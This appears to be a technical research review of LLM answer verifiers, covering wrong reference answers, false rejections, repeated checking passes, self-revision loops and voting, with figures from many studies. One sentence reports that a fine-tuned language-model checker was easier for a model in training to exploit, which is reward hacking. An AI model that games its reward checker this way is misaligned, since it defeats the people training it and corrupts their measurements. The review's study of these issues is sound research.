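The five passes lose 212 correct solutions in total. If every reference were right, they would still lose 158 through ordinary false rejection, so the wrong references account for the other 54, or about a quarter. Wrong references cause most of their losses early, and only about two of the 70 affected solutions remain after three passes. Ordinary false rejection removes between 25 and 32 solutions on every pass. Correct solutions lost on the fifth pass are therefore more likely to come from the verifier's own mistakes than from wrong references.

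The remedies differ too. A majority vote of five passes would lose fewer than one of the 630 solutions with a right reference, because it averages out an occasional false rejection. It would still lose about 59 of the 70 with a wrong reference, more than the 49 that a single pass loses. (The majority vote would also let through about 77 wrong solutions, compared with 15 under all-accept.)

Wrong references also let some wrong solutions pass. Suppose 10 of the 300 wrong solutions match a wrong reference, and the verifier accepts each of these with probability 0.95 per pass. About eight of them survive five passes, which raises the number of surviving errors from 15 to 22 and lowers precision from 97.1% to 95.7%. The ten solutions are 1% of the pool, but those that survive make up more than a third of the remaining errors. Such matches are plausible when a model wrote the references, because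 a similar model may make the same mistake.

### How often are references and answer checkers wrong?

A correct answer can be marked wrong because the reference answer is wrong or because the program that compares the two makes a mistake. A fixed program will repeat either error every time it checks the answer. Published error rates are hard to compare because they have different denominators.

Comparison programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers accepted only 86% of correct answers on average and had the most trouble with answers written in an unusual form. A checker based on a language model raised the share accepted from 84% to 92% on one data set. But fine-tuning such a checker for accuracy made it easier for a model in training to exploit.

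In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, a rule-based checker tested on 500 MATH500 items rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no incorrect ones. The 52 are 10.4% of all items, so the checker must have rejected a larger share of the *correct* answers. The language-model verifier in the same test made both kinds of error. It once accepted a solution that had miscopied the sum in the question and left its final answer box empty.

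According to *Checking the Checkers*, *TinyV* audited 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. That figure is a share of the rejected responses, not of all correct ones. *TinyV* traces these errors mainly to ordinary words in the answer or the reference, which string-matching rules handle badly. Correcting the false rejections during training raised the resulting model's score from 51.8 to 54.5.

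In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) audited checkers without human judges by rewriting each of 4,990 reference answers in ways that cannot change its meaning, such as adding a full stop. A checker that rejects a rewritten answer has therefore made a mistake. Four widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewritten answers. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs of original and rewritten answers.

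Most of these failures had little to do with mathematics. For the library's default configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of them, and a final full stop or line break was often enough. One of the other checkers never rejected a rewritten answer, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of them. It also wrongly accepted every answer that was off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more, although it rejected all such answers for smaller references. Its tolerance was one part in 10,000, so it would treat 10,001 as equal to 10,000 however many times it was run.

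Xin's percentages are not error rates for real model output, because models do not produce the rewritten forms in the same proportions. The percentages also depend on the mix of answers. Removing the 2,000 artificial answers from the 4,990 lowers the best result from 95.2% to 88.3%. It also swaps the top two checkers, although Xin reports that the order stays the same.

Reference answers can be wrong at similar rates. *Checking the Checkers* collects estimates that errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a large collection of graded reasoning steps. The estimate is 62% for a sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries. Yin and colleagues had to drop 45 of their first 267 tasks because the original benchmark's verifier or answer key was faulty. In 35 of these, the software had counted skipped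 tests as passed. The 10% in the worked example is not extreme, although these data sets were not chosen to be representative, and averaging their error rates would mean little.

One study in the same synthesis trained models on reference answers that included the model's own errors. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were such errors and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Only rechecking the references helped. A statistical correction to the training procedure failed even when the researchers gave it the true error rate, because it assumed that errors occur at random across questions.

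Repeated solving can help recheck reference answers, but it also carries a risk. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a project that trains a model on science and mathematics questions, found that some of its answer keys were wrong. To screen the questions, a large model solves each one and a second model compares the result with the key. If they don't match, the question gets four fresh solutions and then, if none of those match, sixteen. The question stays if *any* solution matches.

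This any-accept rule keeps hard questions that a strict rule would discard, but it also gives the model more chances to match a wrong reference answer. If the model reaches that same wrong answer 5% of the time, there is a 56% chance that at least one of sixteen independent attempts will match it and the wrong reference answer will be kept.

### Few pipelines have tested the number of passes

An experiment could follow up on the worked example by filtering the same solutions against the same imperfect references with one, three and five passes, then training a model on each filtered set and comparing the models. A search found no study that does this.

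*SynthRL* (2025) generates new visual reasoning questions and verifies each one by having the model that will train on it attempt an answer. Average accuracy after training was 55.8% with no verification, 56.5% with one attempt per question and 57.2% with several. However, several attempts also give a better estimate of how hard a question is, and the method uses that estimate to choose questions. When a different model verified the questions, accuracy was 55.7%, no better than with no verification. This suggests that the gain came more from matching question difficulty to the model than from removing errors.

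Other studies only compare results with and without a filter, and the effects are small or mixed. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) trained agents on records of work in a computer terminal. On its easier set, the filter removed 28% of the records and the score went from 56.0 to 56.4. On the harder set, it removed half and the score rose from 53.2 to 55.4. The stated uncertainties are two to three points, so either gain could be noise, but discarding half of the data did no visible harm. In *OpenThoughts* (2025), verification may have hurt a 7-billion-parameter model and helped a 32-billion-parameter one. The project's third data set uses no verification.

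Test suites in programming are a closer parallel to repeated passes, because a program usually has to pass every test, which is the all-accept rule. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) reports that adding tests without making them more sophisticated brings diminishing or even negative returns, and that overly rigid filtering discards useful solutions. Richer tests worked better when programs were allowed to fail some of them. *Checking the Checkers* reports a similar contrast for a tool-based verifier with a precision of only 25% to 39%. Discarding whatever it rejected did harm, but using its verdicts to weight votes improved training on every model and benchmark tested.

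A pipeline can measure how many correct solutions its checks discard by running them on a set of solutions known to be correct. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) runs newly generated tests on such a set and removes tests that fail too many of the correct programs. It caps the share of correct solutions lost at 25%, and notes that a large loss is not necessarily worthwhile even if no wrong program survives. This control takes little compute, but it depends on the set being labeled correctly.

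Researchers can also discard much of their data without measuring what each filter contributes. *KARL* (2026) started one training round with 13,882 synthetic question-and-answer pairs and kept 1,218 questions, or 8.8%. This figure does not measure over-pruning, because many of the discarded pairs were duplicates or questions that were too easy or too hard. However, the researchers relied on manual inspection for one filtering step and ran no ablation.

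### Wrong labels in the scoring of verifiers

Wrong references also distort the measured precision of a verifier that does not use them. If the verifier in the worked example instead judges without references and accepts each of the 700 correct solutions with probability 0.95, its true precision after five passes is 97.3%. Researchers who score it with the faulty references count the 70 mislabelled solutions as errors whenever it accepts them, and measure a precision of 87.6%. The measured precision stays below 90% however many passes they add. They might easily mistake this limit for a blind spot in the verifier, much as the 17 faulty MATH-500 items looked like a failure common to 67 models.

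The opposite mistake, a wrong solution labelled correct, makes a good verifier look too strict. Suppose 8 of 100 proofs labelled correct contain a serious error. Each pass catches such an error with probability 0.3 and rejects 1% of the truly correct proofs. The verifier has rejected about 3% of the proofs labelled correct after one pass and 11% after five, so repeated checking appears to discard many correct proofs. But it has rejected only 5% of the truly correct proofs, and most of the rejected proofs contain errors that the graders missed.

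Huang and colleagues ran into this second problem in their study of "pessimistic verification", their name for checking under the all-accept rule. They compared three versions:

- *Simple* verification runs the same check of the whole proof n times.
- *Vertical* verification splits the proof into chunks of a few lines and checks each chunk once, with the whole proof as context.
- *Progressive* verification checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With n rounds, it needs at most 2ⁿ − 1 checks.

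The simple version repeats the same pass, while the other two change what the model looks at. All three tell the model to accept a proof whose only faults are minor and easy to fix. The main test was IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 human-graded solutions to olympiad-level problems. A proof counts as correct only if it received all 7 points.

On the full set, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the proofs labelled correct and rejected about 66% of those labelled wrong (calculated from the published summary score). Progressive verification with up to seven checks accepted 85.0% of the first group and rejected 81.6% of the second. This reduced the share of wrong proofs accepted from about 34% to 18%, but raised the apparent false rejection rate from 8.3% to 15.0%.

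Their main comparisons use balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of correct proofs accepted and the share of wrong proofs rejected. The cost column is calculated from their token counts.

| Verifier and method | Balanced F1 | Cost relative to one check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, one check | 0.78 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, 12 identical checks | 0.87 | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini, progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.85 | 2.4 |
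| Qwen3-30B-A3B, one check | 0.52 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, 12 identical checks | 0.77 | 13 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, progressive, up to 7 checks | 0.79 | 3.8 |

Majority voting, by contrast, barely changed the score as the number of votes grew. This fits the earlier point that a majority vote rarely catches an error that a single pass usually misses. The comparison comes from a preliminary experiment on 300 proofs, after which the researchers left majority voting out.

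They also used the method in a loop that checks and revises solutions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points on the IMO 2025 problems when it answered directly, 17 in a loop with 12 identical checks and 22 in a loop with progressive checks. These appear to be single runs on six problems, and the gains reflect revision as well as checking. False rejections can do harm in another way in the loop, because a correct solution that the verifier rejects goes back for revision and can become wrong. They saw this happen on a second set of 12 hard problems, though final accuracy still rose clearly.

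### What was wrong with the rejected proofs?

Huang and colleagues checked whether the rise in false rejections was real by reading, for each model, 10 to 20 proofs that graders had labelled correct but progressive verification had rejected. They sorted the model's objections into critical errors, minor errors and nonsense.

| Objection | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
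| Critical error | 8 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Minor error | 0 | 9 | 6 | 1 |
| Nonsense | 2 | 2 | 4 | 18 |
| Proofs reviewed | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

They conclude that "most" of the rejections by GPT-5-mini and stronger models identified real, critical errors. The counts only partly support "most". The share was 8 of 10 for Gemini 3 Pro, just under half for GPT-5, and exactly half for GPT-5-mini. Across all three models it was 27 of 50, or 54% (95% confidence interval roughly 40% to 67%), so "about half" would be a fairer summary.

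The evidence is much stronger for a slightly different claim, that few of these rejections were baseless. Only 8 of the 50 were nonsense. The 15 minor errors were real, but rejecting those proofs was still a mistake because the prompt told the verifier to accept proofs with minor faults.

If the 20 reviewed cases for GPT-5-mini are typical, half of its 15% apparent false rejections were correct decisions about mislabelled proofs, and the true rate is nearer 8%. The additional checks may still reject more correct proofs than a single check does. The single check had an apparent rate of 8.3%, but nobody reviewed its rejections, and some of those were probably justified too, so its true rate is probably also lower.

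The review also checked only the labels that counted against the method, so correcting them could only improve its score. If the verifier rejected a correct proof that the graders had marked wrong, the rejection counted as a success, and the review could not uncover the mistake. The reviewers had also designed the method, and the 50 cases may include fewer than 50 different proofs because several models may have rejected the same one. None of this makes the critical errors less real, and the paper prints several for readers to check.

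Qwen3-30B-A3B's balanced F1 improved the most, yet 18 of its 20 reviewed rejections were nonsense. The usual defence of the all-accept rule, that false alarms are rare, does not hold for this model. Acceptance of proofs marked correct by graders can fall by the same amount whether a weak verifier is rejecting good proofs or a strong one is catching the graders' mistakes.

Better labels are hard to get. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 label the proofs in a third test set, which contains university-level problems, and cite the review to support this choice. The review shows that GPT-5 finds errors that human graders missed, but not that it finds all of them. A weaker verifier that misses the same errors as GPT-5 would receive full credit.

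Barkallah and colleagues had incomplete labels rather than wrong ones. They collected 100 mathematics papers, with 109 known errors, whose authors had later announced a correction. After eight runs, both of their methods missed about 40% of the known errors and raised several flags per paper that matched none of them. Some of those flags may point to real errors that no author has announced, so the number of unmatched flags is an upper limit on false alarms. On a set of 16 research-level proofs with detailed referee reports, 77% of the flags from a single run matched an error the referees had found.

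Wrong labels can make a filter that relies on them discard correct solutions. They can also make sound checking look like over-pruning when researchers use them to evaluate it. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from the acceptance rate alone, so they have to read a sample of the rejected solutions. A sample of 20 gives only a rough estimate, since finding critical errors in 10 of 20 proofs is compatible with a true share from about 30% to 70%.

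## What do experiments show about the returns from additional passes?

Few experiments change only the number of checks. An extra check usually comes with a revision, an extra solution or a longer chain of reasoning, and any of these can change accuracy by itself. Results for one of these combinations are therefore weak evidence about another. The newest models in the experiments below date from 2025, so the results may not hold for the strongest current systems.

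### Rechecks inside a chain of reasoning

Long and colleagues found that 85–95% of rechecks only confirm an earlier result, and they take this as evidence that models check too much. But the value of a check depends on both how often it finds an error and how serious that error would be. If each solution contains ten rechecks and one in ten corrects something, the average solution contains one correction, and a single uncorrected error can make the final answer wrong.

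GPT-5, which did the labelling, was instructed to label a recheck "confirmatory" whenever the result stayed the same, even if the recheck had missed an error. The 85–95% therefore includes failed checks as well as unnecessary ones, in unknown proportions.

The share of corrective rechecks varies with the sample. A human expert labelled 1,000 reflective steps and found 482 rechecks, of which 54 (11%) were corrective. In a larger collection of about 10,000 rechecks, mostly on older competition problems, GPT-5 labelled about 30% as necessary. That collection was labelled differently, using a window of text around each recheck and excluding unclear cases.

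A better way to test the value of rechecking is to prevent it. Long and colleagues trained a small classifier to spot sentences that begin a recheck. When the classifier found one, the software inserted a sentence telling the model that the result needed no further checking. They ran three models on five mathematics benchmarks, with 2,294 solutions per model in each condition.

| | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | QwQ-32B |
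|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with normal rechecking | 80.95% | 66.66% | 82.91% |
| Accuracy with all detected rechecks suppressed | 79.56% | 64.21% | 81.21% |
| Reduction in length | 11.4% | 11.0% | 12.7% |
| Accuracy with selective suppression | 81.43% | 65.78% | 83.48% |
| Reduction in length | 8.6% | 7.75% | 8.9% |

Suppressing every detected recheck lowered accuracy by 1.4 to 2.5 points. The rechecks made up about an eighth of the text and prevented 7–9% of the errors that the models would otherwise have made. Each additional correct answer took between 38,000 and 93,000 tokens, as many as four to eight complete solutions. That would be a lot for homework problems but little for a calculation that someone is going to build on.

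These figures are only a rough estimate of what the rechecks contribute. The true contribution could be larger, because the classifier missed some rechecks and models sometimes went on checking after the inserted sentence. But some of the lost accuracy may come from that sentence's false assurance that the result is fine, instead of from the missing check.

Selective suppression was meant to remove only the unnecessary rechecks. For each new recheck, the software looked up the 30 most similar cases in the collection and intervened if more than 80% of them had been unnecessary. This saved most of the same text, and average accuracy rose or fell by less than a point. The first model's largest gain on any benchmark, 3.1 points on AMC 2023, amounts to five solutions out of 160, so there is little reason to think suppression improves accuracy. The results do suggest that much of the benefit comes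 from a minority of rechecks, which past cases help to identify. The experiment doesn't separate first rechecks from later ones, so it can't show whether a third recheck of the *same* result is worth less than the first.

### Checking and revising in rounds

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* measured how often checking and revising makes correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, in eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters. The models wrote their solutions in labelled steps. If a model rejected its solution, it named the first wrong step and rewrote the solution from that step onward. With one check per round, this process made 10.9% of the initially correct answers wrong and corrected 6.2% of the initially wrong ones.

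The two percentages have different denominators, so subtracting one from the other doesn't give the change in accuracy. The study's results for individual benchmarks do allow a direct comparison. The table averages results from five benchmarks covering competition mathematics, common sense and graduate-level science, with 40 problems in one and 100 in each of the others.

| Model | First solution | After the loop | After the loop, with a fallback |
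|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 41.6% | 41.8% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.8% | 26.5% | 26.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48.0% | 48.2% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.8% | 58.0% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 61.6% | 60.2% | 60.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 64.2% | 57.8% | 66.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 67.8% | 63.8% | 71.5% |

The loop barely helped most of the models and lowered the accuracy of the three that had started highest. This is roughly as expected, because a model that is usually right has fewer errors to fix and more correct answers that it could change to wrong ones. The worst result was for GPT-OSS 20B on AIME competition problems, where accuracy fell from 61% to 30%.

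The fallback in the last column repairs most of this damage. The plain loop returned the latest revision even when the model ran out of rounds without accepting an answer, or rejected an answer but then found no wrong step in it. Of the answers that were correct at the start, 77% were wrong by the end in the first case and 51% in the second. The fallback returns the first answer in both cases, which raises the AIME score of GPT-OSS 20B to 63%. The revisions that the model did accept broke 2.5% of correct answers and fixed 6.4% of wrong ones.

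In later rounds, the models recognised a shrinking share of their correct answers. Easy problems leave the loop early, when the model accepts its answer, so the later rounds contain harder problems and those on which the model tends to reject its own correct answers. The decline therefore doesn't show that a tenth check of the same solution is less reliable than the first. Han's model has a similar selection effect.

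### Accuracy from two rounds to five

*A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (Li, Wu and Boulet, 2026) reports accuracy after each number of rounds, which few studies do. It tests several published methods on nine benchmarks with a total of 2,735 questions. In Self-Refine, the model criticises and rewrites its answer until it judges the answer good enough. ProCo has the model answer a separate question designed to test its solution, and ST CoT asks for more reasoning when the model's answers look uncertain. Reflexion used verdicts based on the reference answers, so those verdicts were as accurate as the references. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 64.2% with ordinary step-by-step prompting and no loop.

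| Method | Source of the verdict | 2 rounds | 3 rounds | 4 rounds | 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Refine | the model | 53.8% | 52.6% | 52.5% | 50.9% |
| ProCo | the model | 56.6% | 57.4% | 57.9% | 57.4% |
| ST CoT | the model's uncertainty | 64.2% | 63.7% | 61.2% | 60.1% |
| Reflexion | reference answers | 70.5% | 73.3% | 74.8% | 75.5% |

Most of Self-Refine's harm came early. After two rounds it was already ten points below the model's ordinary accuracy, and it lost only about three more by the fifth. The steady decline in the first row did not recur with GPT-3.5, which scored 61.2% without the loop and 52.2%, 50.4% and 51.6% after two, three and four rounds. ProCo's scores barely changed with either model.

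Li and colleagues reimplemented all of these methods as baselines for their own method, so they had less reason to tune the baselines' prompts. The comparison also doesn't correct for the extra computation that more rounds use. This strengthens the negative result for Self-Refine, because its extra rounds produced worse answers even with more computation.

The contrast with Reflexion suggests that poor verdicts cause much of the damage. When the verdicts came from reference answers, more rounds helped both models. Part of that gain is an artefact, because telling a model that its answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong reveals the right answer. Reflexion's score on StrategyQA, which consists of yes-or-no questions, rose from 80.8% after two rounds to 90.3% after five, while its score on the GSM8K word problems rose only from 88.6% to 89.8%.

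### A self-critic compared with a sound checker

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks with many possible answers. A conventional program can also check each answer with certainty. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it assigns colours to points so that connected points have different colours. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised.

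The paper tested a 2023 version of GPT-4 on 100 instances of each task. In the self-critique condition, GPT-4 judged its own answer and, if it found a fault, tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other conditions, a program judged the answers instead. Unlike much of the work in this area, the paper was peer-reviewed, and it appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

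| Correct answers | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5% | 16% | 40% | 4% |
| Self-critique, up to 15 rounds | 3% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Program gives only the verdict | 36% | 38% | 60% | 10% |
| Program also names the first error | 38% | 37% | 87% | 8% |
| 15 fresh attempts, checked by the program | 28% | 40% | 68% | 9% |
| 25 fresh attempts, checked by the program | 42% | 44% | 72% | 14% |
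| Most common of 15 answers | 6% | 14% | 42% | 4% |

Self-critique raised accuracy in Blocksworld and lowered it in the other three tasks, though the drop of two answers in the Game of 24 could easily be due to chance. A separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier helps explain the difference. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 85% of correct plans and 19% of wrong ones, so its acceptance was useful evidence. In graph colouring, it accepted only 5 of 118 correct answers (4%) and 25 of 382 wrong ones (7%). An accepted colouring was therefore slightly less likely to be right than an unchecked one, and under the Odds Law more passes could not help.

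The self-verification loop failed in Mystery Blocksworld even though GPT-4 rarely accepted wrong plans. It accepted only 2 of 397 wrong plans, but it also rejected 100 of 103 correct ones, so the loop kept replacing its answers until it ran out of rounds.

The table also shows that the written criticism contributed little in most tasks. Fifteen fresh attempts, with no record of the earlier ones, did about as well as 15 rounds of feedback in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, and somewhat worse in the Game of 24. Naming the error made a clear difference only in Blocksworld, where it raised accuracy from 60% to 87%. The fresh attempts also use much less text, since the prompt doesn't grow from round to round. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having enough guesses and a sound verifier. Comparing one attempt with a 15-round loop would make that improvement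 look like the result of checking and revising.

### Nine verdicts on the same solution

*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* also comes close to measuring repeated checks of a fixed solution, because it tested a version of its loop that collected nine verdicts in each round and applied one of three rules to decide whether the model should revise. The paper names these rules after rejections, so its "any" rule, which calls for revision after a single rejection, is the all-accept rule in this report.

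The first two columns of figures below follow from the study's results. The last two are calculated assuming that the nine verdicts were independent and that every solution had its class's single-check acceptance rate.

| Rule | Wrong solutions accepted | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong, if independent | Correct, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 31.7% | 66.9% | – | – |
| All nine accept | 5.4% | 30.9% | 0.003% | 2.7% |
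| A majority of nine accept | 29.8% | 69.9% | 12% | 86% |
| At least one of nine accepts | 65.3% | 94.6% | 97% | nearly 100% |

The verdicts were far from independent. Nine checks let through more than a thousand times as many wrong solutions as the product formula predicts, although they also kept more than ten times as many correct ones. A majority vote was hardly better than a single check, but it would have removed more than half of the false acceptances if the nine checks had been independent.

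A Beta distribution with a verdict correlation of about 0.4 roughly reproduces how often all nine verdicts agreed, for both correct and wrong solutions. At that correlation, nine checks are equivalent to about 2.1 independent ones. The correlation ρ has not been measured for models that check their own solutions, and these are probably the closest published data.

The figure of 0.4 is still only an indirect estimate. The published rates pool eight models, six benchmarks and several rounds. If one model accepts nearly everything and another rejects nearly everything, the pooled verdicts will look correlated even if each model's own errors are independent. Each rule also ran in its own loop, so after the first round the rules were applied to different solutions. The value for a single model could well be lower.

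These verdicts would have made a useful filter. If half of a pool of solutions is correct, keeping only those that pass one check gives a precision of 68%. Requiring all nine checks raises precision to 85% but keeps less than a third of the correct solutions. If the checks were independent, requiring all nine would raise precision above 99.8% but keep only 3% of the correct solutions.

In the loop, however, the same rule turned the most correct answers into wrong ones, 21.4% compared with 10.9% for a single check. It fixed 8.1% of the wrong answers, compared with 6.2% for a single check. Stricter checking sent more correct answers back for revision. The any-accept rule, which revised an answer only if all nine verdicts rejected it, spoiled the fewest correct answers (6.0%) but fixed only 3.5% of the wrong ones. So whether eight additional checks help depends on what happens to the solutions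 they reject.

These acceptance rates and the earlier results on pessimistic verification, averaged scores and votes of five suggest that repetition has a larger effect when a single rejection can decide the outcome than when a system averages the verdicts or takes a vote.

### More solutions or more checks?

A system with a fixed budget can use it to check a solution again or to write a new one. A new solution may be right where the first was wrong, while another check can only help the system decide what to do with the solution it already has.

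*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* reports the numbers for such a comparison but doesn't put them side by side. The researchers also had each model write ten ordinary solutions and took the most common answer. On the same five benchmarks, this vote raised accuracy by 7 to 13 points over a single ordinary solution for six of the eight models. Self-checking and revising, even with the fallback, changed those six models' accuracy by between −0.9 and +1.7 points.

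The two GPT-OSS models were the exception. Voting changed their accuracy by +0.5 and −2.0 points, while the loop with the fallback added 2.2 and 3.7 points. The loop's final scores were 66.4% and 71.5%, compared with 44.5% and 48.5% for voting. Nearly all of that difference existed before any checking, because writing one labelled step at a time had already brought the first solutions to 64.2% and 67.8%. The study limited ordinary solutions to 2,048 tokens, which may have cut off long reasoning and lowered their accuracy.

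This comparison doesn't equalize computation either. Ten full solutions probably used more computation than the average loop, since the loop stopped early on most problems. A test with equal computation might narrow the gap, but for most of these models the loop gained so little that it seems unlikely to catch up.

The strongest evidence for self-checking comes from combining it with extra solutions. In *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), the model generates up to 50 solutions to a problem, then checks and revises each one until it accepts the result or reaches a limit of up to ten rounds. The system returns the most common final answer. The tests used four commercial models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash) on six benchmarks in planning, reasoning, mathematics and programming. The largest reported improvement over other methods was 10.9%.

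Unlike most studies of loops, this one compared methods using the same number of output tokens. One alternative, a plain vote among up to 100 solutions, soon stopped improving as solutions were added. Another checked each solution once, without revising it, and voted among those accepted. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the full method beat both, so revision improved that model's results beyond what extra solutions or single checks achieved.

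Two choices in the comparison favour the full method:

- The cost counts only the text that the model writes. A revision prompt includes every earlier attempt and criticism, and all that reading is free in this accounting.
- For each budget, the researchers report the best setting on the benchmark itself. With Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the full method had 500 combinations of solutions and rounds to choose from, and the plain vote had 100 settings. The best of 500 noisy results will tend to look better than the best of 100.

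Neither seems likely to explain the whole of a ten-point gain, though they could account for some of the smaller ones.

The result is also compatible with the failures of single loops. If a system follows only one chain of revisions, a revision that makes a correct answer wrong loses that answer. With 50 chains, the same mistake changes only one vote, so the vote can still come out right unless many chains reach the *same* wrong answer. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the result to newer models being better at verifying and correcting their work. Both explanations could be true, and running the method with a single starting solution, which amounts to Self-Refine, would help to separate them. According to Chen and colleagues, Self-Refine does reasonably well on a small budget but soon stops improving, because it stops as soon as the model accepts an answer.

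### More solutions against a fixed check

Using all the compute to generate new solutions also has limited benefit when the check is imperfect. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) had models write new programs from scratch until one passed a benchmark's basic tests. They then used a much larger set of hidden tests to check whether the accepted program worked. They drew at least 200 solutions per task on one benchmark and 50 on another, with models from the Llama, Code Llama, Command and GPT-4o families.

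Sampling more programs doesn't make one that passes the check any more likely to be correct. For many of the weaker models, programs that passed were wrong so often that even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o.

Stroebl and colleagues then scored each correct program as 1 and subtracted a penalty for each wrong program that passed. With realistic penalties, the best number of attempts was often below ten, even though the attempts carried no penalty. If the penalty for a wrong program was greater than 1, the best number for a weak model could be zero. As in the earlier example of easy and hard problems, later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

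Stroebl and colleagues found that a larger share of passing programs were wrong when weaker models wrote them. Iyengar found that tests accepted a far larger share of the wrong programs written by stronger models. These findings seem to contradict each other because the first is a share of passing programs and the second is a share of wrong programs.

Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. About 12% of the weak model's passing programs are then wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's, because the strong model writes far fewer wrong programs in the first place.

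With a sound verifier, new solutions keep improving accuracy for longer. In the experiments with GPT-4, going from 15 to 25 fresh attempts raised accuracy in all four tasks, by 4 to 14 points. If the verifier is reliable, extra computation is therefore better spent on new solutions. If it accepts many wrong solutions, generating more will mostly produce more errors that it accepts, and the computation is better spent on checking, provided that the extra checks catch errors the first one missed.

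### Which results isolate an extra check?

Experiments can show how much another pass helps only if they hold the solution fixed. The earlier experiments with identical checks on finished proofs nearly do this, as does the one that reports acceptance rates for nine verdicts, although it pools models and rounds. Most of the others change something besides the number of passes.

| Experiment | What increases | What else changes | Is computation matched? |
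|---|---|---|---|
| *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, acceptance rates | Verdicts per solution, from 1 to 9 | The mix of solutions after the first round | No |
| The same study, accuracy after the loop | Rounds of checking | The solution | No |
| Long and colleagues | Rechecks in a chain, present or suppressed | The rest of the chain, which follows an inserted sentence | No, but the length is reported |
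| Li and colleagues | Rounds, from 2 to 5 | The solution | No |
| Stechly and colleagues | Rounds, up to 15 | The solution and the history in the prompt | Equal limit on attempts, not on text |
| Chen and colleagues | Solutions and rounds together | The solutions, and the final vote | Yes, for output tokens |
| Stroebl and colleagues | Solutions | Nothing in the check | No, attempts are treated as free |

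The extra changes can bias the results in either direction. A loop with careless revisions makes checking look harmful even if the verdicts are informative, as the nine-verdict results show. When a method adds solutions along with checks, the checks can look valuable even though a vote or a few fresh attempts would have produced most of the improvement.

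## What makes a further check informative, and when should checking stop?

A second check's value is what it adds to the first verdict, which can be very different from how good the check is alone. Suppose a pool holds 100 correct and 100 wrong solutions, and verifier A accepts all the correct ones and 30 of the wrong ones. A second run of A might accept 27 of those 30 again, plus three other wrong solutions. Verifier B is weaker, accepting half of all wrong solutions, but because its errors are independent of A's, it accepts only 15 of the 30.

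| Second check | Wrong solutions it accepts by itself | Wrong solutions left after A and the second check | Precision | Information by itself | Information added to A's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A again | 30 of 100 | 27 | 78.7% | 0.49 bits | 0.03 bits |
| B | 50 of 100 | 15 | 87.0% | 0.31 bits | 0.19 bits |

The last column is the *conditional mutual information*. It measures how much the second verdict reduces, on average, the uncertainty about correctness that remains after the first. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, which is also the uncertainty about a solution drawn from this pool before any check. If Y is correctness, V₁ and V₂ are the verdicts and H is uncertainty, then

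I(Y; V₂ | V₁) = H(Y | V₁) − H(Y | V₁, V₂).

This is zero if the second verdict always repeats the first or is decided by a coin toss. A coin would often disagree with the first verifier, but disagreement is informative only if it is more common when the first verifier is wrong than when it is right.

### A verifier from another model family

The most obvious way to change a verifier's errors is to use a different model. Lu and colleagues tested this with 37 models on nine benchmarks. Verifier gain was smallest when models checked their own solutions, larger when they checked solutions from other models in the same family, and largest when they checked solutions from other families. Models that were better at solving problems accepted more wrong solutions from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families.

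Across 108 pairs of verifier and generator from different model families, verifiers accepted more wrong solutions from generators whose solutions were similar to their own. Similarity was measured by comparing numerical representations of the text.

Part of the cross-family advantage probably comes from how the averages were computed. A strong model that checks itself is checking a strong generator, but its cross-family score averages over generators of all strengths. Even a perfect verifier can gain at most 10 points with a generator that is right 90% of the time, compared with 50 points for one that is right half the time. The false-acceptance rates avoid this problem, but they may still reflect the subtler errors of strong generators. A fairer test would compare a generator's verdicts on its own solutions with other families' verdicts on the same solutions.

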